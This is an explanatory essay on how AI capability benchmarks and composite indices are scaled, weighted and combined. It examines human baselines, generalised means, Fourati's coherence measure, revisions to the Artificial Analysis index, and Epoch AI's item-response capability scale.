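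To avoid the ceiling, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a new test with sequences of up to 1,600 items and scored models relative to other models. This helps track progress, but an average score then means average for an AI, and that average changes with every generation of models. Another option is to place people and models on one fitted scale, which keeps the human comparison if enough people take the tests.

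Unlike a percentile, the standardised distance shows the size of a gap, but it depends on how much people's scores vary. If a group of engineers all score between 88 and 92, a machine that scores 80 will be many standard deviations below them, even though it is only about ten points behind. Very large distances also have no useful interpretation in terms of people. On a normal curve, a machine six standard deviations above the average would outperform all but about one person in a billion, and no sample of people is large enough to check that.

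### What Atari scores show about the human reference

The highest possible human-normalised score varies by game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores that researchers still use. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the professional tester 30.5, so an agent with 60 points has a normalised score of 202%. In Pong, these scores are −20.7 and 14.6. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so even a perfect agent, which wins 21–0, gets only 118%.

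A few games with huge scores can therefore dominate an average. If an agent gets 1,000%, 40% and 20% on three games, its average is 353%, although it is well below the human reference on two of them. The median is 40%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) explains that some researchers instead limit each game's score to between 0% and 100%. With that limit, the average in this example is 53%. The limit is sensible for measuring breadth, but it hides progress beyond the human reference.

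The choice of human baseline affects the comparison even more. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared the usual human reference scores with human world records for 58 games. With the usual reference scores set as 100%, the records had a median of about 4,400% and the agent Rainbow had an apparently superhuman median of about 200%. With the records set as 100%, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record on only two games.

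The record holders had often played for several hours, while Rainbow's games were limited to 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the time limit raised its median score only from 2.61% to 2.83%. Most of the gap came from the choice of reference. World records are a fair test of whether a system is "superhuman", but they are too high a bar for ordinary human ability, since each belongs to someone who may have devoted years to one game.

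*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, compares models with ordinary people on 100 games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and the games platform Steam. The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. They set the median human score on each game at 100, limited every model score to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean over all the games. The best of seven models from 2025 scored 8.5.

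The geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, which stops one enormous score from dominating but makes very low scores matter a great deal. If a model scores 50 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35, its ordinary average is 32.5. Its geometric mean is about 13 if scores below 1 are raised to 1, and about 6 if the lower limit is 0.1. The models in the study made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, so the figure of 8.5 depends heavily on an arbitrary limit. Each game also had only about 11 human players. The gap between models and people was large enough that neither problem changes which group scored higher, but they might in a closer comparison.

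None of these measures works if the answer key is wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks of social understanding, humour, ethics and common sense. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model can score 100% on such a test only by matching the answer key, even where most people would answer differently. For subjective questions, the paper recommends comparing the model's answers with the whole distribution of human responses.

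### The median in every domain

Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median in all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but very few people score above the median in all ten.

If the ten abilities were independent, one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share must be higher. If the abilities are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share is exactly one in 11.

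To see why, treat each of the ten abilities as the sum of g and a specific part, as in Spearman's model, with equal weight on the two. g and the ten specific parts are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero. A person is above the median in an ability if this sum is positive, which means the specific part is greater than −g. To be above the median in all ten, −g must therefore be smaller than every specific part. Because the distribution is symmetrical, −g has the same distribution as the specific parts. Each of these 11 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so −g is the smallest one time in 11.

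By the same reasoning, one person in 11 is below the median in all ten abilities. Nine in 11 are above the median in some and below it in others. A typical person's weakest ability is at about the 14th percentile, and their strongest is at about the 86th. The table extends the calculation to systems at the same percentile in every domain.

| System's percentile in all ten domains | People who do at least as well in all ten | People whom the system matches or beats in all ten |
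|---|---|---|
| 14th | 50% | 0.4% |
| 50th | 9% | 9% |
| 86th | 0.4% | 50% |
| 99th | 0.001% | 93% |

Requiring a system to reach the median in every domain is therefore much stricter than requiring it to be like the median adult. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world situations. The same description would fit ten out of eleven people. That isn't absurd, since most people do struggle with something, but it would be odd to base a definition of general intelligence on people and then set a standard that most of them fail.

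There are good reasons to ask more of a machine, however. People can choose work that suits them and ask colleagues for help with the rest. But a company may sell one AI system for every kind of work, so its customers will run into all of its weaknesses. Those weaknesses can also be much more severe than a typical person's. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and an adult who could remember nothing from two days ago would need constant care.

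The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. A system at the median in every domain would match only one person in 11 at everything that person can do. Most people would still be better at something, such as remembering faces or judging what other people want. To match half of all people at everything they can do, a system would have to be at about the 86th percentile in every domain. If an AGI is expected to be able to take over most people's mental work, the median is too low a bar.

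The right threshold therefore depends on the claim. A machine could fairly be called as versatile as an ordinary person if it scored at least around the 14th percentile in every domain and had a typical overall result. Scoring at least the median in every domain is a reasonable standard for claiming that a machine has no weak areas by human standards, which is closer to what most people seem to expect from an AGI. It would be misleading to call that standard "the level of the average person".

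The exact figures depend on the assumed correlation of 0.5, and real abilities won't all be equally correlated. Benchmark builders can avoid the assumption by having the same people take the tests for all ten domains and counting how many meet the proposed threshold. If they recruit different people for each domain, they can find the ten medians but not the number of people who exceed all ten.

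## Weighting the domains and combining them

Benchmark builders who want a single total have to decide how much each domain counts and how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, which researchers call compensation. These two decisions can change the total by tens of points. With the same domain scores, GPT-5 can get 66% or less than 25%.

### Equal, expert and statistical weights

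Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10% to prioritise breadth. Equal weights are easy to explain, and they spare the builder from arguing, for example, that mathematics matters twice as much as hearing. But they aren't neutral, because they depend on how the builder has divided up the abilities, and splitting a domain in two doubles its weight relative to each of the others.

To set expert weights, each member of a panel divides 100 points among the domains, and the builder averages the answers. This works best when the composite has a definite purpose. A law firm's panel would probably agree that avoiding invented citations matters more than recognising a rhythm. A panel on general intelligence has no such purpose to guide it. If half its members give long-term memory 5% and the other half give it 25%, the average is 15%, which no member chose.

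Statistical weights come from the scores themselves. One method uses factor analysis to find the weights that best estimate the general factor. For a test with loading λ, the weight is proportional to λ ÷ (1 − λ²), so three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of about 49%, 30% and 21%. Another method chooses the weights that best predict some outcome, such as success at a job. Item response theory, the method behind fitted scales such as Epoch AI's, also uses the data to determine how much each test counts.

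Statistical weights reflect how the tested systems differ, not how much each ability matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every system in the sample did the same, storage scores would not vary, so factor analysis would give them no weight. The composite would leave out the most serious weakness that all the systems share. The weights would also change as new models were added to the sample.

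### What the weights do to GPT-5's score

The table shows the AGI Scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 under four sets of weights.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Storage and retrieval merged, nine equal domains | 28% | 61% |
| Storage dropped, nine equal domains | 30% | 63% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |

Merging the two long-term memory domains replaces GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 with their average, 2, which gives it a total of 55 out of 90. If the three academic domains, where it scores 29 out of 30, instead count double, its total is 86 out of 130.

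The total changes even more if each domain can have any weight from 5% to 15%. GPT-5's total could then be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%. It would be hard to show that any of these weights is wrong, so saying GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI" is much too precise.

The ranking of the two models is far more reliable than their total scores. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in the other three, so it ranks higher with any positive weights. Rival models of the same generation are rarely so easy to rank. The table shows two hypothetical systems, C and D.

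| | Each of the three academic domains | Each of the other seven | Equal weights | Academic domains doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 10 | 5 | 65% | 73% |
| System D | 6 | 7 | 67% | 65% |

D leads under equal weights, which give the academic domains 30% of the total. The two systems tie when that share is one third, and C leads when it is higher. Because such a small change in the weights reverses the order, there is no good reason to call either system more intelligent.

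### Stated weight and actual influence

A domain's influence on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Suppose a composite gives reading and memory 50% each, and the models score between 88 and 92 in reading but between 10 and 80 in memory. Differences in reading can then change the gap between two models' totals by at most 2 points, while differences in memory can change it by up to 35.

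When the scores in different domains are unrelated, each domain's share of the variation in the total is

w²σ² ÷ (the sum of w²σ² over all domains)

where w is the domain's weight and σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores in it. If the standard deviation is 2 in reading and 20 in memory, memory accounts for 99% of the variation despite having half the weight.

In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Multiplying Astra's gain on each test by the test's weight shows which tests contributed most of those six points.

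| Test | Weight | Astra's gain | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (multi-week office projects) | 15% | About 90 Elo, or 4.5 points | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual knowledge) | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
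| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 9 points | 0.5 |

AA-Briefcase had the largest weight but added less than a point. Terminal-Bench and the hallucination measure, which together had the same weight, added four points.

AA-Briefcase's small contribution depends partly on how its results are converted to scores. The results are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. If it divided by 1,000 instead, Astra's gain on AA-Briefcase would count twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15%.

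Builders can bring each domain's influence on the total closer to its stated weight by dividing the domain's scores by their standard deviation. If they use the standard deviation among models, adding a new model changes every model's total. On a nearly saturated test, the division also turns a difference of one or two questions into a large gap. Using the standard deviation among people keeps totals from changing when models are added and gives a more meaningful unit, but it requires a human baseline in every domain.

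### How much compensation to allow

The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, allows full compensation. Ten points lost in memory cost exactly as much as ten points gained in reasoning are worth. Other means penalise uneven profiles. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. All three belong to one family, the generalised mean:

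M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much a high score in one domain can compensate for a low score in another. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It isn't defined at 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p goes to −∞, the result approaches the lowest score.

Systems A and B, the hypothetical pair that both averaged 60 over reasoning, memory and visual perception, come apart under the stricter means.

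| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (90, 20, 70) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| System B (60, 60, 60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Human medians (50, 70, 90) | 70 | 68 | 66 | 50 |

The geometric mean also gives developers more incentive to improve weaker domains. If A's developer could add ten points to either reasoning or memory, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3.3 in both cases. The geometric mean would rise by less than 2 for reasoning but by more than 7 for memory.

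The appropriate mean depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If each task requires only one ability, and each ability is needed equally often, both systems will succeed 60% of the time, as the arithmetic mean implies. If every task requires all three abilities, and failures are independent, A will succeed 12.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7) and B 21.6% (0.6³). The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product. Real work includes both kinds of task, so no single mean is right for all of it.

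The choice of mean matters less when no domain score is very low. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, breaks down the Artificial Analysis score of Mistral Large 4 into 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The arithmetic mean is 26.0, the geometric mean about 24 and the harmonic mean about 22.

### Fourati's coherence measure

In October 2025, shortly after the AGI Score appeared, Fares Fourati of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology proposed a stricter way to combine its ten domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain because the domains depend on one another. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires storage. Similarly, engineered systems are often limited by their weakest component, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues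 also acknowledge.

Fourati adds that people's abilities are positively correlated. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that losing one ability disables the rest.

Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with the same score in every domain gets that score overall, and a system with uneven scores gets less than their arithmetic mean. Fourati started from the version of GPT-5's profile that adds up to 58%.

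| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over the whole range** | **7%** | **24%** |

GPT-5's zero for storage causes most of this fall. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes this value as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor. Recalculating with other floors and with the profile that adds up to 57% gives quite different results.

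| Value used instead of zero | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

GPT-5 is the same in every row. If the floor is meant to be the least competence a test can detect, one in a million is far too low. A test with 100 questions can't detect competence below 0.01, and the storage domain has only ten points. If GPT-5 had earned one of those ten, its coherence would have risen from 23% to about 48%, but its AGI Score only from 57% to 58%.

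This sensitivity can also produce a strange ranking. With Fourati's floor, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage gets about 38%. That is ten points less than GPT-5 would get with a single point for storage, even though GPT-5 does no better in any other domain. It is hard to see why a tenth of the available points should outweigh everything else. Someone who regards memory as indispensable might accept a low score for a system without any, but a zero on the AGI Score can simply mean that a system narrowly missed a pass mark.

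The range of exponents is another arbitrary choice. Fourati says a moderate range avoids both hiding serious weaknesses and reducing every uneven profile to zero. A range from 0 to 1 would also be moderate, but averaging over it would give GPT-5 about 45%.

Fourati also tries the geometric mean within domains. This lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%, mainly because the model scored zero on adaptation, which is worth only one of the domain's ten points. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. A simpler explanation is that the results of strict means depend heavily on how finely the builder divides the abilities, since having more headings makes a zero in one of them more likely.

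### Coherence without zeros

Fourati also applies the measure to four models' results on 17 existing benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest coherence, at 67%, only five points below its arithmetic mean of 72%. Its lowest score is 23.4%, on a difficult mathematics contest.

The type of mean changes the order of two other models in this data.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
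| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 17% |

GPT-5.1 has the higher average, but it scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%. That is a real weakness, and a measure of balance can reasonably penalise it. The effect of the mathematics contest is more troubling. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%, a difference that could easily be chance, yet raising GPT-5.1's score to 1.6% would lift its harmonic mean from 11% to 14%. Strict means give the most influence to the lowest scores, which on a short, difficult test may depend on one or two questions.

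In support of the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the version of Chollet's grid puzzles before ARC-AGI-3, are closer to its 24% on this measure than to 58%. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored about 10%. Similarly, GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

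This is poor evidence, because the percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, while GPT-5's low coherence comes mostly from its inability to remember things for days, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require. Almost any total would also agree with some benchmark, since GPT-5.1's results on Fourati's 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%.

The agreement between coherence and ARC-AGI-2 scores didn't last. Later models passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2, but with Fourati's floor, a system that scores zero for storage can't have a coherence above about 38%, however good it is at puzzles. Even in Fourati's own data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 67% for coherence. To validate the measure, researchers would have to show that it is better than the arithmetic mean at predicting success in work that requires several abilities.

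Fourati is right that an average can hide a severe weakness, and also says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Publishing the arithmetic mean with the lowest domain score would show the weakness without the need for a floor or a range of exponents. GPT-5's result would then be "57%, lowest domain 0%".

### Keeping an index up to date

The AGI Score's weights have stayed fixed, but its published results stop at GPT-5. Artificial Analysis evaluates new models constantly, so it has to keep replacing saturated tests. Version 5.0.1 of its index, current since November 2026, has four categories worth 25% each.

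| Category | Tests and their weights in the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks at a command line) 15%, CritPt v2 hard subset (research-level physics) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15% (accuracy 10%, avoiding hallucination 5%), HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam) 10% |

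The categories overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, but the model works at a command line, as it does in Terminal-Bench 4.0. These two tests and FrontierCode together make up 40% of the index. The index is also mainly text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so they have almost no weight in the total.

The company released nine numbered versions of the index between January and November 2026. These made the largest changes:

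- **Version 4.0 (January)**, which replaced three saturated tests, lowered the top score from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat.
- **Version 4.1 (June)** put more weight on tasks in which models work as agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it was saturated.
- **Version 4.2 (September)** dropped GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, for the same reason, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf.
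- **Version 4.3 (also September)** introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.
- **Version 5.0 (October)** added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science and replaced or removed several other tests.

Contamination was another reason for the changes. Tests with private questions or answers had 20% of the weight in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0.

These improvements make scores from different versions hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with a score of 63, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it released version 4.1.1. The same model scored 51 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0. Astra scored two points higher than Opus 5 on version 4.3, but it would appear ten points worse if its September score of 53 were compared with Opus 5's August score of 63.

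Revisions can also change how models rank. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra. Within a week, the two were tied in version 4.3. One of the tests it added was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59% and Fable 52%.

The effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was larger. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose developer had not yet released the weights), was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). After weighting, almost 7 of those 12 points came from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, both new to the index. Kimi scored 34% and 37% on them, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59% and 68%. A policymaker using the index to judge how far open models lagged behind would have reached very different conclusions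 depending on the version.

Weights can also affect which model ranks first. Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 at launch with 58, one point ahead of Astra. It scored 4 points higher than Astra on FrontierCode but 11 points lower on CritPt, where Astra's best result came at high effort. Moving 10% of the total weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would shift the comparison by 1.5 points, probably enough to put Astra first. By 17 November both had fallen behind newer models, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

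Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided in September that the best models were improving too fast to wait. It recalculates current models' scores after each revision, so scores in the live ranking are consistent with each other but not with those in old news reports. Alongside version 5.0, it launched a separate Progress Index to track progress over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an estimate based on item response theory.

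The revisions also removed a link to human performance. In June, Artificial Analysis set the scale of GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, so that human experts scored 1,000. In the autumn it tied the scale to a DeepSeek model instead, and version 5.0 dropped the test altogether. The Artificial Analysis page *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* compares Astra's score of 57 with a median of 37 for similar models, which helps buyers but doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

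### Diversity and stability

A composite is supposed to cover different abilities, but the more its tasks differ in how they rank models, the more the overall ranking depends on how the builder combines the tasks. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024) by treating a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

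Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings instead of scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. First, if every voter ranks X above Y, the combined ranking must also place X above Y. Second, the order of X and Y in the combined ranking must depend only on how voters rank them relative to each other. Third, no single voter may always decide the outcome.

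In practice, the second condition often fails. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. X's average rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6, so X leads. Then a third model, Z, joins the comparison and comes last on the three tasks that X wins, and between Y and X on the other two. X's average rank is now 1.8, while Y's is still 1.6. Y now leads, although neither X's nor Y's performance has changed and Z ranks last overall.

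Averaging scores avoids this, since a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. But changing a test can still change which model leads overall, even if the same model stays ahead on each test. Suppose two models take two tests of two-choice questions. On the first test, X scores 90% and Y 70%. On the second, X scores 50% and Y 64%. X leads on average, 70% to 67%. Now suppose half of the answer key for the first test is replaced with coin flips. The expected scores on that test move halfway towards 50%, to 70% for X and 60% for Y. X is still better on the first test and Y on the second, but Y now leads on average, 62% to 60%. The noise has reduced the first test's influence without changing its stated weight.

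Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They defined diversity as how much the tasks' rankings disagreed, and sensitivity as how much irrelevant changes could alter the final order. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. A builder could get a very stable ranking from ten algebra tests, but it would only reflect ability at algebra.

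The rankings from a composite of general intelligence will therefore depend somewhat on the weights, because the composite has to cover many domains. Its builders should measure how much, for example by drawing thousands of random sets of weights and counting how often each system leads. If every division of the total weight among the ten domains is equally likely, System D beats System C in about 62% of draws, which is close to a tie, while GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in all of them.

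## Fitting one ability scale to many benchmarks

Average scores are comparable only between models tested on the same benchmarks, and dropping a saturated benchmark means new averages can't be compared with old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both problems by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it.

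### The curve

The method adapts item response theory (IRT), a statistical framework from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. IRT normally works with single questions, or items. A student's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the item's difficulty, which share one scale. Ho and colleagues put an AI model in place of the student and a whole benchmark in place of the item:

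expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, as on the curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted. The slope determines how fast scores change around that point. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can then solve most of the others.

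Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, but WeirdML stays informative over a much wider range.

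Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores, whereas Zhou and colleagues rate what each question demands. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. The fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Difficulty therefore means difficulty for AI models, which is a problem when comparing them with people.

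### Linking models that took different tests

In a hypothetical example, System E takes only an easy benchmark, System G takes only a hard one, and System F takes both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. With a slope of 1, the formula can be turned round to give

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
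| System E | 50% | (3%) | 0 |
| System F | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| System G | (98%) | 60% | 4.0 |
| **Difficulty** | 0 | 3.6 | |

E scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. F scored 90% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 2.2. F scored only 20% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1.4 below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3.6. G scored 60% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 0.4 above that difficulty, at 4.0. The percentages in brackets are predictions for the tests that E and G didn't take.

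The comparison between E and G depends entirely on F. If F had scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 90%, G's estimated capability would be 4.7, even though G's own score would be the same. A real fit has many such links and finds the values that best match all of them together. It also has to estimate the slopes, which these four scores can't determine.

Epoch AI's early data contain a similar chain. Llama 2 70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and GPT-4o mini scored 91%. On a mock version of the AIME, a maths competition, GPT-4o mini scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-4o mini's scores on both benchmarks help to link Llama 2 to GPT-5. The fit placed Llama 2 at 117, GPT-4o mini at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

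The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 about 2.65. The ECI instead places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, differences can be converted from one scale to the other but ratios can't, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

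### What the method gains

A fitted scale can still compare models after individual benchmarks saturate. GSM8K can no longer distinguish the best models, but it still helps to place models from 2023 on the scale, and harder benchmarks place the stronger ones.

Nobody has to set weights by hand either. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to show that a result counts for more where the benchmark is sensitive. If a system's only known result is a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, its estimated ECI is 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75. If that score is 95% instead, the estimate is 176, with an uncertainty of 4.

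The choice of benchmarks still acts as a hidden weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, just as splitting a domain does in an equally weighted average. Fitting the curve to individual questions would avoid this, but only overall scores are available for many benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues used the long time series to study trends and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In moderately noisy simulated data, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. In the real data, the method detected an acceleration from 0.35 to 0.69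 units a year around April 2024. Given the rate of false alarms, this result needs support from other evidence. Data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, suggest a similar acceleration in 2024.

### What it assumes

The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. In Epoch AI's early data, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Falcon-180B had almost the same ECI (113.6 and 114.0), which implies similar scores on any benchmark, but they scored 84% and 54% on GSM8K. Ho and colleagues noticed similar misfits among stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They cite a separate Epoch AI analysis that treats this pattern as a second dimension.

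The method also assumes that missing results don't bias the fit, but developers can choose which scores to publish. If a model's true level is 50% on two equally difficult benchmarks, but by chance it scores 40% on one and 60% on the other, publishing only the 60% would raise its estimate by about 4 ECI points, given a slope of 0.1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the problem and says that the index includes Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

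Test conditions also have to be comparable, and in the external data they often aren't. A better harness for one model can lower another model's estimated capability. In the example above, if a better harness had raised F's score on the hard benchmark from 20% to 30%, the benchmark would have looked easier and G's estimated capability would have fallen from 4.0 to 3.4.

The size of the gaps between models also depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about three times as much on the S-curve. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than claims that one advance was twice as large as another, even though Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that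 a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

### How the paper tested the fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three or fewer results. The fitted curves explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of around 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to sort models into generations, but not to predict a model's exact score on a particular test.

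They then varied parts of the analysis to see how much the results changed. Using a different benchmark as the anchor made little difference. When they dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimated rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on those they don't. This difference is equivalent to two or three months of progress, but it could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far behind they are.

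The estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### The index in 2026

By June 2026 the ECI combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That is 24 points above GPT-5, released 15 months earlier, for an average gain of about 19 points a year, compared with about 13 at the original paper's rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

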